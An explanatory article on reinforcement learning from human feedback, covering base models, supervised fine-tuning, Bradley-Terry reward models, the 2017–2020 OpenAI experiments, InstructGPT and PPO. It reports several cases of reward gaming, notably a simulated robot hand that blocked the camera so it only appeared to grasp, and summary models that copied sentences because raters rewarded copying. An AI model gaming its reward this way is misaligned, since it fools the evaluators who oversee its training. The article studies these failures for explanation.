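# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for chatbots, and the limits on scaling it

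## Why a text predictor needs further training to become a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. From 2022 it was the standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and ChatGPT is its best-known product. RLHF needs a great many of these judgements. Many practitioners came to think that the supply, cost, speed and quality of human judgements held them back more than any gap in the theory, though others thought the theory was the problem.

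A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the network on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. At each position, training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and training can run over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is all the training that follows, and it is meant to shape how the model behaves.

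### A base model continues the text

GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, responded to the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" with a similar request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jurafsky and Martin (2026) reprint this output in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. In their second example, an instruction to translate "The small dog" into French produced an English sentence about a small dog crossing the road. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, answered the moon landing request. Its reply, printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

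GPT-3's output is a reasonable guess if the task is to continue a document. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the model looks for the pattern the words would fit on a random web page, where a line like that could easily be an item in a list of exercises. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), attributes the failure to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

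The same thing happens with a larger model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what looks like stray web-page text, including a search line and a remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

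Both outputs contain the right name, so the base model had already learned the fact. A user can often get at such facts by writing a question in the form of a document. After the prompt "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", as Jurafsky and Martin explain, "Charles" is a likely next word, because the web has many question lists in that format. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reported that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

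Lambert holds a similar view and cites the Allen Institute for AI's small OLMoE model as an example. The institute released a second version with little changed except the post-training, and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert does not accept the stronger claim that post-training only teaches style. In the online edition of the *RLHF Book*, he points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests.

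Base models and chatbots differ less than they did in 2020. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mixture of training data. But when Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gave an instruction to two versions of a recent three-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the base version still treated it as text to complete.

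### Learning from written answers

Developers can teach a base model to answer requests through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and developers continue training the model on these pairs. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count, and the prompt serves as context. After enough pairs, the most probable continuation of a request is a response to it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models trained on a wide mix of instructions learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks outside the collection. Barolo reports that InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 written demonstrations, a tiny amount compared with the base model's training data.

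Even a dataset that small needs people to write every answer well. One multilingual project, Aya, drew on 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages to produce 204,000 examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, call this kind of work time-consuming and costly, but they also note that developers can use templates to convert older research datasets into instructions, or check examples drafted by a language model. The expense of writing examples was a burden, but it probably doesn't fully explain why developers looked for another kind of training.

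Copying written answers also limits what a model can learn. Training on an answer makes each of its tokens more probable, one at a time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed that this objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose an example answer says that astronauts "landed" on the Moon in 1969. Expecting "touched down" and expecting 1972 both count as token errors, and the objective does not treat the wrong date as more important. The same objective also trains the model to imitate the writers' poor answers along with their good ones.

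Copying example answers also gives the model no negative examples. Lambert says that SFT teaches the model one specific response, whereas RLHF also shows it what kind of response to avoid. A model that has seen only good answers has never seen a fluent but made-up answer rated below an honest "I don't know."

SFT also differs from actual use. During SFT, the model predicts each token from correct text written by a human, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes it has already made. *RLSR* (2025), a paper proposing a replacement for SFT, argues that the constant guidance of human text limits how far the model can explore and generalise. Even a model that imitated the examples perfectly would only match the level of the people who wrote them.

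### Choosing between answers

RLHF relies on the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves or define "better" in a formula. Lambert gives the example of poems, where it is easy to say which of two is better but hard to write a masterpiece. Similarly, a user recognises a helpful answer at once, but no one has a formula for how helpful a piece of text is.

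*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this argument about robots before it was applied to chatbots. It is unclear how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to measure how well it has scrambled an egg. Demonstrating the task is also hard if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. But a person with no technical training can watch two short clips of the robot and say which looks closer to the goal. The researchers used about an hour of such choices to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also found that, in some settings, people could compare clips more easily than give them numerical scores.

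Answers used for comparison also don't need to be as good as those used for SFT. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a pair from a public dataset, written in response to a prompt about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is a plain yes, while the chosen answer admits ignorance, then falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. Neither is good, but training on such pairs seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better. SFT would have trained the model to copy the chosen answer, including the false claim.

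Early evidence suggested that training on human judgments could make a model better than the written examples it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues first trained models to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then trained them further on people's comparisons of summaries. Readers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. The human summaries were a modest standard because they came from the people who wrote the posts, not from professional editors, but a model trained only to imitate them had no obvious way to exceed it.

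Explaining how a chatbot learns from comparisons requires some terms from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward for how well it did, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The rule it uses to choose its next action is called the policy. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the policy might be to switch the heater on below 70°F, and the reward is positive whenever the room stays near the target temperature. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token, and the model receives the reward once, for the whole answer.

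A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but a chatbot's has to come from the judgement of a rater, a person paid to judge model answers (papers also say labeler, annotator or crowdworker). Trial and error needs far more attempts than raters could read. Christiano and colleagues called the direct use of human feedback as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They put a second network between the raters and the program. In RLHF for chatbots, this network is the reward model. Developers train it on the raters' comparisons until it can give any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. The raters then only need to judge a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest. Its scores are only predictions, so its errors about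 the raters' preferences also affect the chatbot's training.

The usual recipe therefore has three stages:

1. Imitation: developers turn the base model into a passable assistant with SFT.
2. Reward model: raters compare pairs of the assistant's answers, and developers train the reward model on the results.
3. Reinforcement learning: the assistant writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

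Chatbots are first trained to imitate human demonstrations because trial and error works badly when the model starts out poor. If every response rambles like a web page, there is little good behaviour to reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, reports that starting from a model fine-tuned on good demonstrations brought significant gains over starting from the base model. It is less clear whether this fine-tuning is strictly necessary. The survey mentions one team that instead started with a 70-billion-parameter model and a carefully worded prompt, but that team did not compare the two approaches directly.

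The more recent recipe in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook draft, dated August 2026, adds a later stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and allows another language model to choose in place of the raters.

### Short of judgements, or short of an idea

An assistant's quality depends on several things, including the base model, the computing power, the written examples, the comparisons and the training method. The binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would improve the assistant most at a given time. It can change as a company improves one part of the process. For example, once the company has hired enough raters, its reward model may become the binding constraint, and hiring more raters would then do little.

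One view is that human judgement was the main limit on RLHF. On this view the method was sound, but comparisons cost money and take time, and careless ones can do harm, so progress depended on recruiting more raters, instructing them better and collecting their choices faster. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that training and evaluation were "increasingly bottlenecked by the data and metrics used for a particular task". This is consistent with either a practical limit or a problem with the method, since a shortage of data can be fixed by collecting more, while a poor metric may need a new idea.

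Hiring more raters cannot fix every weakness of RLHF, because the method assumes that a person can tell which answer is better, and for some work that assumption is shaky. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) examined summaries of whole novels, where a rater would have to read the entire book before judging a single summary. The researchers estimated that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times as much per item as their own approach, which was to split the book into sections, have a model summarise each one, and let raters judge the larger summaries against the smaller. The resulting summaries were mostly sensible, but they matched human-written ones for only about 5% of the books, and the researchers left open how many real tasks can be divided up in this way. Where a task needs expert knowledge that raters lack, a larger budget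 may only produce more unreliable judgements.

The two answers are harder to separate than they look, because good ideas often work by getting more use out of a scarce supply. The reward model was an idea that got more training out of a small number of human choices. Splitting up the novels did something similar. So even if a new idea helped, supply may still have been the limit.

A better test is to hold the method fixed and ask how much the assistant would have improved with more human judgements of the same kind. If doubling the number of careful comparisons would have made it clearly better, and nothing else available would have helped as much, then human judgement was in short supply. If the extra comparisons would have changed little, and neither a bigger base model nor more computing power would have produced the improvement, then the method needed a new idea. The answer may differ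 between 2022, when the task was to write a good reply, and 2026, when models work through long tasks on their own.

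## 2017 to 2020: learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but raters who compare two answers only indicate which is better, not by how much or whether either is good. To turn these choices into scores, researchers used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Three projects with overlapping teams, mostly at OpenAI, tried it on simulated robots and video games in 2017, on short pieces of text in 2019 and on summaries in 2020.

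### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters pick one over the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the logistic function of a − b, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

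Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won a village chess tournament. In one answer, the chatbot says it doesn't know, and the reward model gives that answer a score of 1.2. In the other, the chatbot makes up a winner, and the score is 0.4. The scores differ by 0.8, so the reward model predicts a 0.69 probability that a rater will pick the honest answer.

The scores come from a neural network, and for chatbots that network is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Its first scores are arbitrary. Training looks for the network that makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole collection is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and reversing the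 sign gives a quantity to minimise, called the loss. Each comparison contributes

loss = −ln P(rater picks the chosen answer) = ln(1 + exp(rejected − chosen))

where "chosen" and "rejected" stand for the scores of the two answers.

In the chess example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater picks the honest answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater picks the invented winner. A surprising choice also changes the network more, because the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores equals the probability the model gave the rejected answer. The gradient has size 0.31 if the rater picks the honest answer, which widens the gap, and 0.69 if the rater picks the invented winner, which narrows it.

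Noisy raters limit how low the loss can go. If raters split 69 to 31 on pairs like this one, a gap of 0.8 gives the best possible prediction, and the average loss is still 0.62. Giving every pair even odds would result in an average loss of 0.69. A single choice on a close pair carries very little information, which is one reason developers need so many comparisons.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8 and the prediction at 0.69, so comparisons cannot establish where zero should be. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another does not show that the first answer is better. The size of the gap does matter, since doubling every score would raise the prediction from 0.69 to 0.83. But reinforcement learning works best with rewards in a familiar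 range, so developers usually shift and rescale the scores before using them.

The model assumes that one number can stand for everything a rater cares about, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose raters pick A over B 69% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time. Each result implies a score gap of about 0.8, and the two gaps add up to 1.6, so the model must predict that raters pick A over C 83% of the time. But raters who attend to accuracy in one pair and tone in another may well prefer C to A, and then no set of scores fits all three results. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed, but that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices with this loss anyway.

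Raters are also interchangeable in this model. If half of them always prefer the brief answer and half always prefer the detailed one, the choices split evenly and both answers get the same score, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

Under the formula, the chance of picking the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but a tired rater can still press the wrong key on an easy pair. With a gap of 6, one such mistake produces a loss of 6.0, about as much as sixteen ordinary agreements in the chess example. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the loss from that mistake to about 3.0.

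### Robots and Atari games

In the 2017 experiments, raters compared video clips one to two seconds long. The network gave a reward to each moment, and the team put the total for each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater could also declare a tie, which counted as half a choice for each clip. If a rater said the clips were impossible to compare, the team dropped the pair.

The policy practised while contractors compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward network trained on the comparisons collected so far. To save labour, the team trained several reward networks and sent contractors the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

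The researchers chose tasks that already had a reward formula or a game score, hid it from the policy, and used it to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human choices were usually only slightly less useful than choices from a program that knew the true reward.

Seven Atari games needed more human comparisons, 5,500 per game, and the results varied more. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

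OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons while accumulating about 70 hours of practice. The same post says that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version of their paper.

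Christiano and colleagues estimated that contractors took three to five seconds per pair, so 5,000 comparisons came to about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. So, by their account, human labour was no longer the overwhelming cost once the policy learned from a reward model rather than directly from the raters. But this depended on clips that an untrained person could judge at a glance, and comparing two summaries of a news article takes longer than a few seconds.

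Even this small operation had logistical problems. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and the team asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They worked at uneven rates, so the comparisons bunched up at certain stages of training. Progress on one robot, Hopper, was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. On many of the games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from the program that knew the score. The researchers suspected that a mixture of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven timing made the human comparisons less effective.

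The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the team collected them all at the beginning, the reward network had seen only the policy's early behaviour, so its rewards guided the policy poorly later on. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep making comparisons while the policy trains.

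A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Raters approved, and the reward network correctly predicted their approval. Better scheduling could not have solved this problem, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced it. OpenAI fixed it by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth, and warned that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

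### Language models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Raters working through the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four pieces of text. Reading the prompt takes time, and a choice among four gives more information per reading than a choice between two. The pairwise formula extends to four options, with the chance of picking an answer equal to exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. The team then trained the policy on the reward model's scores with the PPO algorithm, adding a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities.

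In an earlier version of the project, raters gave scores from 1 to 10. A score in principle carries more information than a choice, but good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. This made it hard to tell which raters were working carefully.

In the easier tasks, which concerned style, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, raters preferred it to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For happiness, the team also trained a model with an automatic classifier in place of the raters. The classifier had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

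Summaries were much harder. The team used 60,000 human choices for each of two collections, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Its copying was somewhat selective, and it almost always skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello". Still, raters slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text, which require no training to produce.

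Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence copied from an article is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model trained only to imitate human summaries produced 8 accurate Reddit summaries and 19 accurate news summaries. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had given them no instruction against copying.

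That does not explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to the human summaries. The researchers read the human summaries and thought they were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut: "if the summary copies, then select it." As with the robot hand, training had succeeded in teaching the policy what raters rewarded.

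Ziegler and colleagues then measured how often two people picked the same option out of four:

| Who is choosing | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers often disagreed with each other, so part of the noise came from the task. One summary might leave out a key point while another contains a small error, and people don't agree on how to weigh one flaw against the other. But on Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers, which fits the idea that the raters shared a shortcut.

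Collecting more choices of this kind didn't reliably help. On Reddit, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and on news 62% of the time. The researchers attributed the Reddit result to noise, and each figure comes from single training runs, so this isn't strong evidence that more data was useless. In their conclusion, they wrote that "the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality".

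### The trouble with collecting choices during training

The team partly blamed the way it had collected the choices. Following the lesson from Pong, it had raters judge text from the latest version of the policy during training. This seemed to help with summaries, since raters preferred the resulting models to ones trained on choices about the original model's text 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news. It made no difference for the style tasks.

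The system was awkward to run. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during each run, and training paused whenever the raters fell behind. Sampling text, training the reward model and training the policy all depended on each other, so a bug in any part broke the whole process. To fix a bug, the researchers often had to switch to collecting all the ratings in advance, then switch back.

Speed also made it harder to check the raters. OpenAI reported that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model produced the text. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But by the time a careless rater was caught, some of their choices might already have gone into the reward model. The test questions also used text from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy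 changed. The team often noticed drops in quality only after a run had finished.

Checking also cost money. The 60,000 choices exclude the test questions and the work that Scale AI threw away. Ziegler and colleagues say that for a short run, this extra labour could easily exceed the labelling that the experiment used.

During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy toward the text that raters would like least. The same bug reversed the KL penalty in a way that kept the language fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep, and the raters, who were reading the output all along, had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested giving raters a way to do so, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly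 line halt production.

For future work, the team proposed collecting human judgments in batches. Raters would judge a large set of outputs, and the developers would train a reward model on those judgments and hold it fixed while they trained the policy. Raters would then judge a new set of outputs from the improved policy. Collecting each batch could take much longer, which would leave time to check the data. The team also expected the full dataset to stay small because human data is expensive, so retraining the reward model from scratch on all of it would be easy.

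### Summaries again, with closer attention to the raters

Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan in 2020. They collected about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of Reddit summaries, in large batches, and went back to showing raters two options instead of four.

The bigger change was in how OpenAI worked with its raters. According to its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters in the earlier project often gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to hurry. The researchers spent a long time reading summaries to work out what they meant by a good one. They trained new raters, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-to-one video calls and kept checking how often the raters agreed with them.

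Agreement between raters and researchers improved in 2020, at least relative to how often researchers agreed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters matched researchers' choices 77% of the time, while researchers matched each other 73% of the time. In 2019, raters had matched researchers much less often than researchers matched each other. The percentages from the two years can't be compared directly, because random choice between two options, as in the 2020 task, already gives 50%.

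A summarization model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human-written summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback beat the human summaries 65% of the time after correcting for length, and 70% without the correction, because raters liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write up to the length limit. The same model wrote good summaries of news articles, although all the human feedback had concerned Reddit posts.

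Raters gave the model's Reddit summaries a perfect overall mark only 45% of the time, and some summaries contained errors. Training the policy harder against a fixed reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

The better raters may not account for all of this, because other things also changed between the two projects. The models were much larger, and training started from a model that could already write summaries, which probably reduced the copying by itself. When Ziegler and colleagues tried that starting point in 2019 with their original raters, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. But those raters preferred the model that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit, so the better starting point did not fix the problem with their judgments. Nobody ran the new models with the old raters, so the size of each effect is unknown.

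Rohin Shah, commenting at the time on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), considered the importance of data quality a main result. He thought batches of data helped mainly because researchers could examine a whole batch before using it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that anyone who had worked with hired labellers already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact, and added that other researchers used cheaper crowdsourcing because they lacked OpenAI's time and money.

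Nostalgebraist also objected that the final summaries seemed to have been judged by the same people whose choices had trained the model. A model trained on a group's choices should score better with that group than a model trained without them. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same warning about their own results. The 2020 model's win over human summaries therefore partly measures how well it fitted one group's taste, though the result still has value because the raters' choices now agreed closely with the researchers'.

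Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for a day, on top of the wages. OpenAI said that, because of the cost, it had not tried spending a similar budget on high-quality written summaries and training a model to imitate them. A model trained on summaries by good professional writers might have performed closer to the one trained with reinforcement learning.

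## 2022: the three-stage recipe behind ChatGPT and Claude

The summary projects each trained a model for one kind of task, but an assistant has to handle whatever people type. In March 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, which applied the same method to general requests. In April Anthropic, which later released the Claude chatbot, described its own assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

### InstructGPT's data

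OpenAI needed realistic requests. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so raters wrote the first prompts. For some, raters made up any task they liked. Others included a few worked examples, or matched uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained early models on this material, put them on a web page called the Playground and collected what customers typed there. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal details out of the training set. Nearly half of the prompts used for the reward model asked for new text, such as a story. Another 12% were open questions, and 11% asked for ideas.

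*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* divides the training prompts into three sets:

| Stage | Prompts | What raters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of four to nine model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing |

The written answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on the raters' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. When the team trained GPT-3 on them, its predictions of held-out answers started getting worse after one pass through the data. But people preferred the model's own answers after longer training, and the team settled on 16 passes. How well the model predicted held-out answers was therefore a poor guide to how good its own answers were.

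For the reward model, raters ranked several answers to each prompt, again to save time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With at least four answers each, 33,000 prompts yielded at least 198,000 pairs before the team dropped ties.

These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate judgements, so counting them can overstate how much human judgement a dataset holds. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A is better than C. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data, because the same answer appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step solved this and improved the model's accuracy on new comparisons. It also saved computing power, since the network processed each answer only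 once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Training a reward model at the larger size was unstable, and using one in the next stage would have taken much more compute. Because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, the team shifted all the scores so that the raters' written answers averaged zero.

### What reinforcement learning maximises

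In the third stage, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The average reward is the reward model's score, averaged over the prompts and over the answers that the policy writes to them. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's:

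KL(policy, reference) = average of ln(policy's probability of the answer / reference's probability of the answer)

This average is also over answers that the policy writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and developers can apply the penalty one token at a time. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

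*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers like the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. Without it, the best possible policy would always answer a given prompt with the single response that scores highest for that prompt.

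Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, β is 0.5, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The reward model scores the better answer 1 and the worse one 0. A policy that always gives the better answer gets a reward of 1 but has a KL of 0.69, so its objective is 0.65. A policy that stays at 50% gets a reward of 0.5 and has a KL of 0, so its objective is 0.5. The best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time, for a reward of 0.88, a KL of 0.33 and an objective of 0.72. If β falls to 0.1, the KL penalty is weaker, and the best policy gives the better answer almost 100% of the time.

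These figures come from an exact formula for the optimum:

best policy's probability of an answer = reference's probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, with β at 0.5, the better answer gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and the worse one gets exp(0), or 1. Dividing 7.39 by the total of 8.39 gives the better answer a probability of 88%.

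*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solve the formula for the reward, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, best policy)

Z depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, so training cannot change it. Training can only shrink the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy matches the formula.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, the rewards act as evidence about which answers are good, and the best policy is the posterior. On this reading, reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model could already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But the reweighting can be drastic. If β is 0.05 and one answer scores 1 higher than every alternative,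 its probability can rise from one in a million under the reference model to 99.8% under the best policy.

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the formula's result, because Z cancels it out. This is convenient, since comparisons only reveal differences between scores.

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If training fully optimized the objective at that value, a chatbot choosing between two answers that started out equally likely, with scores only 0.1 apart, would give the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time. Yet a gap of 0.1 means the reward model predicts that raters would prefer that answer just 52% of the time. Training probably stops well before the optimum. OpenAI's team tried other values and found that people rated the answers poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

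### One update with PPO

Developers can't apply the formula directly to a chatbot, because calculating Z would require scoring every possible answer. They also can't use ordinary gradient methods to adjust the policy to raise the reward, because the reward arrives only after the program has picked a series of separate tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm developed on simulated robots and Atari games (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*).

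To begin an update, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT), and the program records the probability of each sampled token. The reward model then scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the scores.

Some prompts are easier than others, so a score means little without an expected score to compare it with. PPO therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. For the question about the village chess tournament, the reward model gave 1.2 to the admission of ignorance and 0.4 to the made-up winner. If the value function predicted 0.7, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.3, ignoring the penalty. Although both scores are positive, training will make the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

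The last step changes the policy. For each token, the program calculates the ratio of the new probability to the old one and maximises

the smaller of: ratio × advantage, and clipped ratio × advantage

where the clipped ratio cannot go below 0.8 or above 1.2. Suppose a token in the honest answer had a probability of 10%. Raising it improves the objective until it reaches 12%, after which there is nothing more to gain from this batch. For a token in the invented answer that also started at 10%, the gains stop at 8%. Taking the smaller of the two quantities means that clipping never hides a mistake. If an update pushes the honest token down to 5%, the objective counts the whole loss. The policy then answers a new batch of prompts, and the cycle starts again.

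Clipping only removes the incentive to move further, so a probability can still overshoot. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an easily computed approximation to a strict limit on each update, which would take more complicated mathematics to enforce. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, setting the score of a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, because its score on one task was extremely low. Versions that instead penalised the KL from the previous policy averaged between 0.62 and 0.74.

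PPO for chatbots uses both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping restrains how far each step moves the policy from its previous version, but small steps add up. Thirteen increases of 20% would raise a token's probability from 1% to over 10%, and InstructGPT's policy went through 500 batches, or 256,000 answers. The KL penalty restrains the policy's total distance from the reference model.

This setup runs four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. When OpenAI's team tried a range of rates on its two smaller models, every plain PPO run above a certain rate failed.

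### Best-of-n, a simpler alternative

A reward model can improve a chatbot without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If one answer in twenty is excellent and the reward model ranks those answers above the rest, the user sees an excellent answer 56% of the time with 16 tries and 96% of the time with 64.

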